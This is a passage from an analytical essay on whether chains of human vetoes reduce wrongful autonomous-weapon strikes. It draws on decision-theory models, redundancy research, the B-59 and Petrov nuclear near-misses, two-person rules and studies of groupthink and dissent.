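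Sah and Stiglitz also study committees that need only some of their members to agree. If two votes out of three were enough to approve an attack, the reviewers in the example would block just 0.7% of justified attacks but approve 10.4% of bad ones, even if their errors were independent. In theory, it is better to require each panel to be unanimous and let a second, independent panel of three reconsider whatever the first refuses. The two panels would approve only 1.6% of bad attacks and block 2% of justified ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough such stages, fallible people could make almost perfect decisions, and that only the cost of the extra reviews prevents this.

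For lethal force, a second panel has other drawbacks. It cannot help if both panels believe the same informer, and a commander who wants the attack could respond to the first refusal by simply asking somebody else. It also removes the individual veto that is central to the claim, since no single person could permanently stop an attack.

### "Always" and "never"

Nuclear planners face an extreme version of this trade-off, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. He explained it to a US Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017). Nuclear weapons must always be available to the president, even after a surprise attack, because otherwise an enemy could gain by striking first. But nobody must ever use them by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement can make it harder to meet the other.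 If a government lets lower-ranking officers launch, an enemy can't disarm it by killing its leaders, but an officer who misunderstands the situation could start a nuclear war. Code locks stop thieves and mutineers, but they would also stop a loyal crew that could not get the code in time.

A wrongful approval breaks the requirement that a weapon never attack when it shouldn't, and a wrongful refusal breaks the requirement that it always attack when it should. A government can tolerate many more wrongful refusals from a weapon that could destroy a city than from one that shoots down drones over a base, so the right number of vetoes depends on the weapon.

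Feaver also describes a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds that the leaders may not know about or fully understand. A rule that blocks one justified attack in seven would give commanders such a reason. They might keep all three vetoes on paper but collect the signatures in advance for a week of missions, or describe a homing drone as semi-autonomous because its operator has supposedly chosen the target.

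Reducing both kinds of failure at once requires better judgement. A reviewer with more time and better information approves fewer bad attacks and refuses fewer good ones. Feaver therefore thinks the best nuclear reforms give the president and advisers more time to decide, as long as the weapons remain usable.

### How added safeguards can backfire

After September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he gives three reasons, all of which apply to some extent to people who approve attacks.

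One problem is shared failure, which engineers call common-mode error. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the rest. In Sagan's example, 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. Boeing made a similar calculation for its 777 and concluded that two engines would be safer than three or more. Similarly, each additional guard at a nuclear site might be working for terrorists.

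This argument is weaker against vetoes than against engines or guards. A treacherous guard can let attackers in, but a treacherous officer who holds one of three vetoes can't launch anything alone. As long as everyone else behaves as before, another veto cannot increase the number of wrongful attacks, though shared failure limits how many it prevents, as in the 10% example. The main exception is that every new reviewer needs access to plans and communications, which gives hackers and spies one more way in.

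Sagan's second reason is that people often make less effort when they believe others will do the job, which he calls social shirking. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Carroll (2004) discusses the case in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, a commentary on Sagan. The second pilot was meant to identify the helicopters independently, but he couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

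Hospitals provide more systematic evidence, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. If the second nurse had independently missed one error in five, the reduction would have been 80%. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, nurses may carry out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of checks are fully independent. In most of the others, what the first nurse says or does influences the second, and observers found no significant benefit from checks of that kind. Like people who approve attacks, nurses are trained professionals who repeat a routine check under time pressure, and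 almost every case they see is fine.

Even conscientious reviewers may relax their standards. In the 1985 model by Sah and Stiglitz, each level of a hierarchy sensibly sets a lower standard than a decision-maker in a polyarchy, who can approve a project alone, because it knows that another level checks the same project. This does no harm if the other level really does check, but if officers overestimate how carefully their colleagues look, they all lower their standards too far.

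Several vetoes become worse than one only if shirking is severe. Three people with independent errors would each have to approve more than 58% of bad attacks to do worse than one person who approves 20%. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, makes a similar point about guards in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In Sagan's illustration, each guard starts out 75% effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards provide no protection. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, protection rises far above Sagan's peak and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. No public data showed which assumption was right, but Bunn considers the multipliers more plausible because people with experience of guarding nuclear sites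 keep using large forces.

Sagan's third reason is overconfidence. People take bigger risks because they trust the safeguards. He applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after unusual cold impaired the rubber rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The night before, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them that a second ring would seal the joint if the first one leaked. But the cold impaired both rings, so the backup failed for the same reason as the original. The official inquiry instead emphasised the pressure to launch, while Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision in depth, blamed a culture in which engineers had gradually come to accept abnormal risks.

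Overconfidence is the hardest of the three problems to see in a chain of vetoes, because it can change which attacks people propose. With 10% shared failure, going from one reviewer to three roughly halves the share of bad attacks that get through. If planners then propose twice as many bad attacks because they expect the reviewers to catch them, about as many civilians die as before. A minister might also allow autonomous weapons near villages because three people have to sign. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Overconfidence alone did not make security worse in the simulation, but it made it easy for common-mode errors to do so.

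### Reviewers who know and want different things

The best reply to Sagan is that the layers of review can differ from each other. Two reviewers with separate sources are less likely to believe the same false report. If separate sources cut shared failure from 10% to 5%, and each reviewer still errs 20% of the time overall, two reviewers approve 7.4% of wrongful attacks. With 10% shared failure, any number of reviewers would approve at least 10%. Two reviewers also block fewer justified attacks than three. A government that wants fewer wrongful attacks should therefore pay for a second source of information before a third reviewer.

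Reviewers are less likely to shirk if they have different incentives. An analyst who is personally accountable for judging whether anyone is living in the valley can't assume that the lawyer has checked. A reviewer from outside the unit that plans the strike gets no credit for a successful attack and has less reason to trust the unit's file.

But specialisation can also remove the redundancy that made several vetoes attractive. If only the analyst examines the facts, n is 1 for a factual mistake, however many people sign. At least two people need to check the same fact in different ways. Before the drone flies, one analyst could study aerial video of the valley while another asks aid workers where the displaced families are camping. Each could write down a conclusion before seeing the other's. The review of nurses' checks similarly recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with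 the original order before looking at the first nurse's result.

Giving reviewers different roles does less to prevent overconfidence, because the people who take bigger risks may be planners and ministers who don't review individual attacks. They might be more cautious if they knew how well the vetoes worked. Bunn recommends using mock break-ins to learn more about guards. Armed forces could test reviewers in a similar way, by adding deliberately flawed target files to the approval process during exercises and recording who approves them. The results would show how often each reviewer errs and, if they all miss the same files, how much less the vetoes protect than they seem to.

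## Nuclear precedents: the submarine B-59, Stanislav Petrov and the two-person rule

Without published tests of this kind, defenders of human checks mostly argue from history. They usually cite two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, whom admirers credit with preventing nuclear war. Both men probably helped avert a disaster, but it is doubtful that either had the kind of veto that the proposal for autonomous weapons requires.

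### The B-59 under the depth charges

In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines were on their way there, and the US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. The torpedoes were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002).

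On October 27, American warships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. The United States had described the signal to Moscow three days earlier, but the submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University.

In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, compares the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. He says they went on for about four hours, with only emergency lighting on board. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C near the engines. Carbon dioxide built up, and the officers on duty fainted one after another. In a 1997 talk, *Vice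 Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov said the crews were also short of drinking water and followed the crisis only through snatches of American public radio. They understood that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

Valentin Savitsky was the captain. Ivan Maslennikov was the deputy political officer, who looked after the Communist Party's interests aboard. Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and was chief of staff of the brigade that included all four submarines.

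### Conflicting accounts of the order

In Orlov's account, B-59 was still submerged when, after an especially violent explosion, Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky was exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, and he shouted that war might already have started: "We will die, but we will sink them all." Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not report what either man told him.

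Other accounts report what Arkhipov said. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a news report from a 2002 conference in Havana that Orlov attended, says Arkhipov pointed out that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* says he argued that the Americans were only asking the submarine to surface. Nobody seems to have recorded what Maslennikov said.

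Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, placed the crisis later, after B-59 had surfaced at night to recharge its batteries. American aircraft flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing guns. Savitsky thought the war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The National Security Archive (2022), which recorded Ketov's account in 2012, adds that the command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

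Two more crew members, Anatoly Leonenko of the torpedo section and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, remembered orders both before and after surfacing, according to Peace News, which draws on Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, *Nuclear Folly*. In their version, the American destroyer Cony flashed an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, and Arkhipov read it and shouted down to stop the preparations. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's book, reports that Leonenko himself passed on Savitsky's order to prepare for firing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the command never got through.

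In his own account, Arkhipov reported no order from Savitsky and never mentioned his own part. He told the 1997 audience that the searchlights blinded Savitsky, who physically could not give orders, and that once Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. He did say that a commander in that position might have dived by instinct and then assumed he was at war.

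| Witness | Where he was | Savitsky's order | Why no torpedo was fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Given while submerged | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Given after surfacing | Arkhipov saw the signals and called him back |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, away from the conning tower | Given twice | Savitsky relented the first time; Arkhipov saw an apology the second time |
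| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | None | It became clear that the aircraft was not attacking |

The only one of these witnesses who was on the conning tower therefore says the least. He also had a motive for saying little, since he regarded the newspaper article that first revealed the incident as part of a campaign to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Burr and Blanton note that in 2002 the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ten years later, however, Ketov said that Savitsky had. Savitsky probably gave an order, since three men who were aboard report one. But they published their memories decades afterwards, and the later accounts may have borrowed from the earlier ones.

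How close he came to firing is even less certain. The warhead needed preparation, and some people regard the order as a brief loss of temper, according to The National Interest's *Did You Know?*. Orlov thought an accident was a bigger danger than a deliberate launch, because exhausted men were handling machinery in terrible conditions.

### Whether the torpedo needed three consents

In the popular story, Arkhipov's part becomes a formal veto. Sullivan's *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba* reports that Orlov said in Havana that three officers had to approve a launch, and that two wanted to fire but the third refused. If so, Maslennikov must have voted to fire, and Orlov's account is the only evidence of his position. Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed Ketov for the Archive, has also said that two other officers had to confirm the captain's order.

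Orlov's written account, published the same year, mentions a consultation but no vote. Arms Control Wonk (2010) instead suggested that the three officers had privately agreed to vote if they could not reach Moscow. A later review on the same site notes that Plokhy does not confirm any vote.

Ketov's account of the commanders' instructions does not include a vote either. In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stricker quotes him as recalling that a vice-admiral listed three cases for using the nuclear torpedo: a hole in the hull below the waterline, a hole above it caused by gunfire, or an order from Moscow. The vice-admiral then advised the captains to use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. But on another of the submarines, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo reportedly told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Stricker writes that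 each torpedo had such an officer, who slept beside it and was the only person with the keys. The officer on B-59 might have provided further protection, but nobody knows whether he would have refused.

The Russian documents on the operation are still classified, so whether three consents were compulsory remains an open question. If they were, B-59 is a real example of premise 1, in which one person's veto stops an attack. If Savitsky merely asked for advice, his willingness to listen protected the American ships, and a more stubborn captain could have ignored Arkhipov.

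Either way, Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and a more senior post in the brigade, so he was not defying a superior. The incident therefore provides little evidence about premise 3, which depends on junior people refusing orders. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov also had better information than the captain, because he could see the signal lamp while Savitsky was trying to get below. That would support giving reviewers separate views of the target, as well as choosing calm reviewers.

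### What Petrov's report could do

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving American silos. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the superpowers were very poor. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

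Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He told The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, since a first strike would have to destroy the Soviet forces that could retaliate. The satellite system was new, and he knew enough about it to distrust it. Operators saw no missile exhaust in its images, and ground radars did not confirm an attack, although they could detect missiles only later in their flight. He reported a false alarm, though he privately thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

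Petrov could not launch anything. He reported to the command of the warning system, which would have passed a warning to the General Staff and the political leadership, who would have had to order any retaliation. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because leaders would never have acted on one source. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the ground radars did give the leadership a second source, physically separate from the satellites.

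Soviet leaders also had choices short of a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that their forces were designed to strike even after a surprise nuclear attack, which reduced the need to fire on the first warning. In a crisis, leaders could raise the alert level, which meant dispersing mobile missiles, sending submarines to sea and loading bombers with nuclear weapons. A mistaken report from Petrov might have led to a higher alert, which would still have been dangerous because the Americans might have taken those movements for preparations to attack.

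Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became a leading specialist on nuclear command, argued that the Soviet system in 1983 expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. If he was right, an official warning of five missiles could have been disastrous even with several people above Petrov, because they would all have relied on the same false information and had only minutes to question it.

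Petrov was valuable because he examined the evidence before it reached everyone else. He had no veto, since any of his superiors could have overruled him. But a person who stops false information at its source can prevent a shared failure that three later signatories would miss. An analyst who checks whether the vehicles in the valley really are rocket launchers has a similar job. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly.

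Petrov overrode a machine that had misidentified clouds as missiles. On B-59, however, the danger came from an exhausted man. A machine following the instructions Ketov remembered would not have fired, as long as its sensors correctly reported that the hull was intact.

### Two keys and a code

The US armed forces have built some of their nuclear checks into equipment, so that these checks do not depend on the right person being on duty. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

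In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers compare the codes in a launch order with codes kept in a locked safe, then turn their launch switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to operate them all. Even together, the two officers can't normally launch missiles immediately. Five centres share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and an immediate launch requires commands from two centres. If only one centre sends the command, the others have time to cancel it.

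This arrangement stops two conspirators in one centre, but it also limits the effect of refusal. Blair pointed out that if three of the five crews refused a valid order, the other two could still launch the missiles. The designers did not want a few reluctant officers to be able to disarm the country.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It prevents the people holding the weapon from arming it until a higher authority sends the code, and too many wrong attempts can disable the weapon. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had physical access to some of them.

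People can weaken even a mechanical check. Blair wrote that the Air Force, worried about delays, set the code that unlocked its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the all-zero code is an example of the workarounds Feaver warned about in his paradox of control.

Both devices mainly guard against unauthorised action by subordinates, not against a mistaken or criminal order from the top. Launch crews check whether an order is authentic but are not told why it was given or what the missiles will hit, so they have little basis for judging whether it is lawful.

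Armed forces could fit the same devices to autonomous weapons fairly cheaply. The drone that hunts rocket launchers could require two operators and a code from headquarters before take-off, and the code could expire after one mission. But a commander who wanted to attack the displaced families could send the code.

### The president and the informal checks

Only the president of the United States can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase with the attack options, and the president uses a code card to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon's command centre. The president may consult the defense secretary, generals or anyone else, but does not need their agreement. Congress has no part in the order. This arrangement serves the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, because a second required approval could be impossible to get during a surprise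 attack.

The duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order does not let officers reject a lawful one that they consider insane. At the 2017 Senate hearing where Feaver testified, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said he would have declined to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. A senator asked what would happen next, and Kehler said he did not know. A president could presumably dismiss the general and give the order to a deputy.

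In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about Nixon's state of mind. He reportedly told military commanders to check any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear one, with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying it out. Much of the evidence comes from Schlesinger himself, and no written instruction has become public.

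In January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gathered the officers who would handle a nuclear launch order. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that he went through the procedure with them, told them he had to be part of it, and asked each to confirm that they understood. Milley later told the Senate that he had been reviewing existing procedures and had not inserted himself into the chain of command. The chairman advises the president and passes on communications but has no authority to approve or block a launch.

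Nobody knows whether either arrangement would have worked, because neither president gave such an order. An officer who delayed a launch to call Schlesinger would have had to choose between the defense secretary's private instruction and the president's legal authority, perhaps with missiles on the way. The arrangements were also risky, because a general who can block a reckless president by private agreement might block a sensible one the same way. But they do show what people close to the system thought it lacked. It has many safeguards against a rogue crew but no reliable one against a reckless president.

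A government that wants protection from its own leaders therefore has to legally require a second person's consent. This would be easier for most autonomous weapons than for nuclear missiles, because few conventional attacks have to be launched within minutes to save the country.

### From a few alarms to thousands of strikes

Nuclear near-misses are a biased sample because everyone who studies them lives in a world where no alarm led to nuclear war, whether the people involved were reliable or merely lucky. If human checks had a 90% chance of preventing war in each of ten independent nuclear crises, they would prevent it in all ten about 35% of the time. A clean record is therefore some evidence that the checks are reliable, but it can't rule out a 10% failure rate.

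Failures involving conventional weapons in the same crises receive less attention as evidence about human checks. On the day that Savitsky called for his torpedo, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against standing orders, according to Arms Control Wonk. The 1983 attack on a Korean airliner was another failure, since it involved a chain of officers as well as a pilot. A fair assessment would include these cases alongside Arkhipov and Petrov, as well as justified attacks that somebody wrongly refused, though few books cover such refusals.

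Chance played a large role even in the successes. Arkhipov could have sailed on one of the other three submarines. According to the historian Serhii Plokhy, Arkhipov had time to act because the signals officer's searchlight got stuck in the hatch, and Big Issue calls the escape "dumb luck". Petrov was an engineer who only occasionally worked as duty officer, and he thought a colleague with purely military training might have reported an attack.

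Defenders of human checks can accept all of this and reply that, if it was luck that a second senior officer was aboard B-59, navies should put one on every submarine with nuclear weapons. Their best argument is that a single refusal that prevents a nuclear attack would justify decades of salaries for the extra officers. Burr and Blanton write that the United States would have answered a Soviet nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the crisis, said in Havana that such an attack could easily have escalated into a full nuclear exchange.

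The selection problem does little to weaken this argument, which needs only one real case and not a high success rate. But the argument does require that Arkhipov's refusal made the difference. If the officer with the keys would have refused anyway, or Savitsky would have calmed down within a minute, Arkhipov's presence added less than his admirers think. Still, when the possible loss is a nuclear war, even a small chance that he made the difference is enough to justify the post.

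Drone strikes are much more frequent than nuclear launch decisions, and each does much less harm. In the earlier example with independent errors, a third veto blocked about 140 justified attacks for each wrongful one it prevented. Preventing one nuclear launch would easily outweigh that many refusals, but preventing one strike on a farm lorry probably would not, especially if some of the blocked attacks would have stopped rockets from hitting a town.

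Routine also changes how people review attacks. Savitsky and Petrov each had good reason to hesitate because the decisions they faced were extraordinary. Someone who approves forty similar drone strikes in a shift has much less reason to pause over the thirty-first. That person will probably behave more like the nurses who double-check medicines than like Arkhipov.

The nuclear precedents support extra vetoes most strongly for rare attacks that could cause a catastrophe, such as releasing a swarm of autonomous weapons over a city or striking a nuclear power's early-warning radars. Two refusals during the Cold War cannot show that reviewers regularly catch bad attacks, so defenders of extra vetoes for everyday strikes need other evidence that they do.

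## Whether different roles and temperaments produce independent judgement

If Ketov is right, Arkhipov was both calmer and better informed than the captain of B-59. Supporters of a chain of vetoes over autonomous weapons hope to use differences in temperament, information and role. But premise 2 requires people's mistakes to be largely independent, and differences in temperament contribute much less to that independence than differences in information.

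### Role, information and temperament

Temperament covers caution, aggression and readiness to dissent. Suppose two officers read the same file on the wooded valley, and both conclude there is an 80% chance that the vehicles there are rocket launchers. The bold officer requires 70% and approves the attack, while the cautious one requires 90% and refuses. The bold officer would approve everything the cautious one approves, so if both must approve, the pair performs exactly like the cautious officer alone. If the bold officer approves 20% of bad attacks and the cautious one 10%, together they approve 10%. Two people with the same error rates but independent mistakes would approve 2%. The cautious officer also blocks more justified attacks. If a lying informer raises both estimates to 95%, both officers approve.

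Two real people never read a file in quite the same way, so a second officer usually adds a little more than this. Temperament can also lead to new information, as when a cautious officer asks for another flight over the valley before deciding.

Differences in information work more directly, because two separate sources have to go wrong before both reviewers are deceived.

A person's role is what they are answerable for. A planner who has to stop rocket fire looks for launchers, while an officer who has to answer for civilian deaths looks for signs of civilians, such as tents. Their mistakes become more independent if their roles lead them to look for different facts. If they both read the same one-page summary, their roles only affect what they do with it.

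Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes an experiment in which groups played prison administrators dealing with a riot. When the experimenters held participants accountable for their decisions, especially as individuals, the groups found it harder to agree, took fewer risks and made better decisions. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women.

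Armed forces may be able to test for readiness to dissent. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, developed a 26-item measure of it in four studies with 1,481 people. But a high score would show only that someone objects readily, and a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't help distinguish good attacks from bad ones.

### Kennedy's advisers in October 1962

On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and called in advisers. Most of them, like Kennedy, at first expected to bomb the missile sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. That afternoon, Defense Secretary McNamara and his deputy spent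 40 minutes outlining three options: diplomacy, a blockade with continued surveillance, or an attack.

Opinions changed over the next three days. McNamara came to favour the blockade. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took up the argument. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, kept pressing for an air strike. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, changed his mind more than once.

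On October 19 the Joint Chiefs held to their position and agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning, although their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, resisted adding an invasion, according to *Friday, October 19, 1962*. Kennedy met them that morning to say he would start with a blockade, and History News Network describes the meeting as more an announcement than a consultation. Kennedy argued that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", and that America's allies cared far more about Berlin than about Cuba. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, replied that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

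Much of this disagreement came from their roles. The Chiefs were answerable for destroying the weapons in Cuba, while Kennedy was also answerable for Berlin, the alliance and American cities. Two days later, Taylor asked his colleagues how likely an air strike was to hit the known targets. The Air Force chief answered "90 percent", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. That is a good result for an air force, but a president has to consider the other 10% and any missiles that nobody has found.

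At least one adviser, Llewellyn Thompson, contributed separate knowledge. He had recently been ambassador in Moscow and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, personally. On October 27 Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would remove the missiles without a public trade for American missiles in Turkey. Thompson told him he disagreed, and Kennedy's public reply to Khrushchev followed Thompson's advice.

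Neither the hawks nor the doves in the room knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. Qureshi (2026) argues in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the advisers also shared a mistaken belief that the missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, when Khrushchev was responding to the missiles in Turkey and to covert American operations against Cuba. Historians still disagree about Khrushchev's motives, but if Qureshi is right, a week of argument among very different people did not correct a basic error.

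Caution still helped by keeping American troops away from the warheads, though it did not reveal them. A cautious temperament can limit the damage from a shared failure if waiting is fairly safe, as it was in the first days of the crisis, but it is less helpful when rockets are already landing on a town.

The outcome depended heavily on Kennedy, because none of his advisers had a veto. If he had agreed with the Joint Chiefs, McNamara and Ball could not have stopped the bombing. He tolerated blunt disagreement and secretly taped the discussions. Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that only Kennedy and possibly his brother knew about the taping, so the recordings are good evidence of how openly people argued.

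But his tolerance had limits. At a meeting on October 20, one participant said that the United States would have to be prepared to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, also urged a negotiated settlement, and Qureshi writes that the White House smeared him as an appeaser. Yet a week later, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey, according to Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*, and he told only some of the advisers.

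### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

Eighteen months earlier, Kennedy and many of the same people had approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis wondered how such able advisers could have accepted "such a stupid, patchwork plan", as Yale Alumni Magazine quotes him. He attributed it to groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He argued that Kennedy's advisers avoided groupthink during the missile crisis, partly because Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would talk more freely.

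The theory has held up only in part. Janis thought cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, was the most important cause, but Esser found little support for this in 25 years of research. A statistical summary of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Aldag and Fuller object in *Beyond Fiasco* that people generalised the theory widely from a few cases and that it lacks consistent empirical support. Documents released since Janis wrote also suggest that Kennedy was worried about the political consequences of cancelling the invasion, which would have troubled him even in a group of strangers.

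Esser also describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who divided the missile crisis into two decisions. McCauley classified the first, a quick agreement on a tough military response, as groupthink. In the second, the group carefully considered what form that response should take. By his count, five of eight supposed causes of groupthink were present when the group chose the blockade, the same number as in the Bay of Pigs decision. Those causes therefore can't explain why the blockade decision was so much better.

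The evidence about leaders is stronger. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer facts or fewer solutions. In one, leaders who stated their preferred solution early usually got it, but members of their groups privately agreed less with the group's decision than members of other groups did with theirs. McCauley likewise concluded that some advisers on the Bay of Pigs went along in public without being convinced. In a chain of vetoes over autonomous weapons, a commander who speaks first is therefore probably more dangerous than friendship among the reviewers.

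### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A commander could try to guarantee disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each attack. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, has tested whether this works as well as real dissent and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They chose among eight amounts, from $75,000 or less to over $525,000, and everyone began below $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages attributed to the other members. In some groups, one supposed member sincerely argued for a high award. In others, that member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. In the rest, nobody disagreed.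 People who faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original opinion.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether people ignore a devil's advocate because they assume the objections are an act. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same script each time. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate really held the opinion, some knew that he or she held the opposite one, and some did not know. None of the three versions made much difference to the number or quality of the solutions that people produced afterwards. People produced more solutions, and more creative ones, when the same words came from someone whom nobody had asked to object.

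A third experiment, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), used 201 employees and managers instead of students. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Appointing a devil's advocate may still help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite reviews which found that the technique improves group decisions, though they suspect that the extra structure may explain some of the benefit. The person in the role can also lose acceptance in the group, according to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). Colleagues would probably soon stop listening to an officer whose job was to oppose every strike.

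Schulz-Hardt and colleagues then tested real disagreement on a problem with a correct answer. Groups of three students had to choose the best of four pilots for an airline. Each student knew only some of the facts, and those facts made the best pilot look mediocre. The group could identify the best pilot only by combining what its members knew.

| What members knew and preferred beforehand | Groups that chose the best pilot |
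|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Partial facts, all preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Partial facts, members disagreed but were all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Partial facts, members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, because it made people talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the choice for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. One group that agreed from the start chose its pilot without mentioning a single fact.

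The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and in a well-known 1985 experiment, groups with conflicting preferences did no better than groups that agreed (12% against 24%). Unlike reviewers of an attack, the students also knew that a correct answer existed and that they had to find it. The most striking result, in the first row of the table, is that every group with all the facts succeeded. Letting reviewers see each other's information may therefore do more good than choosing argumentative reviewers.

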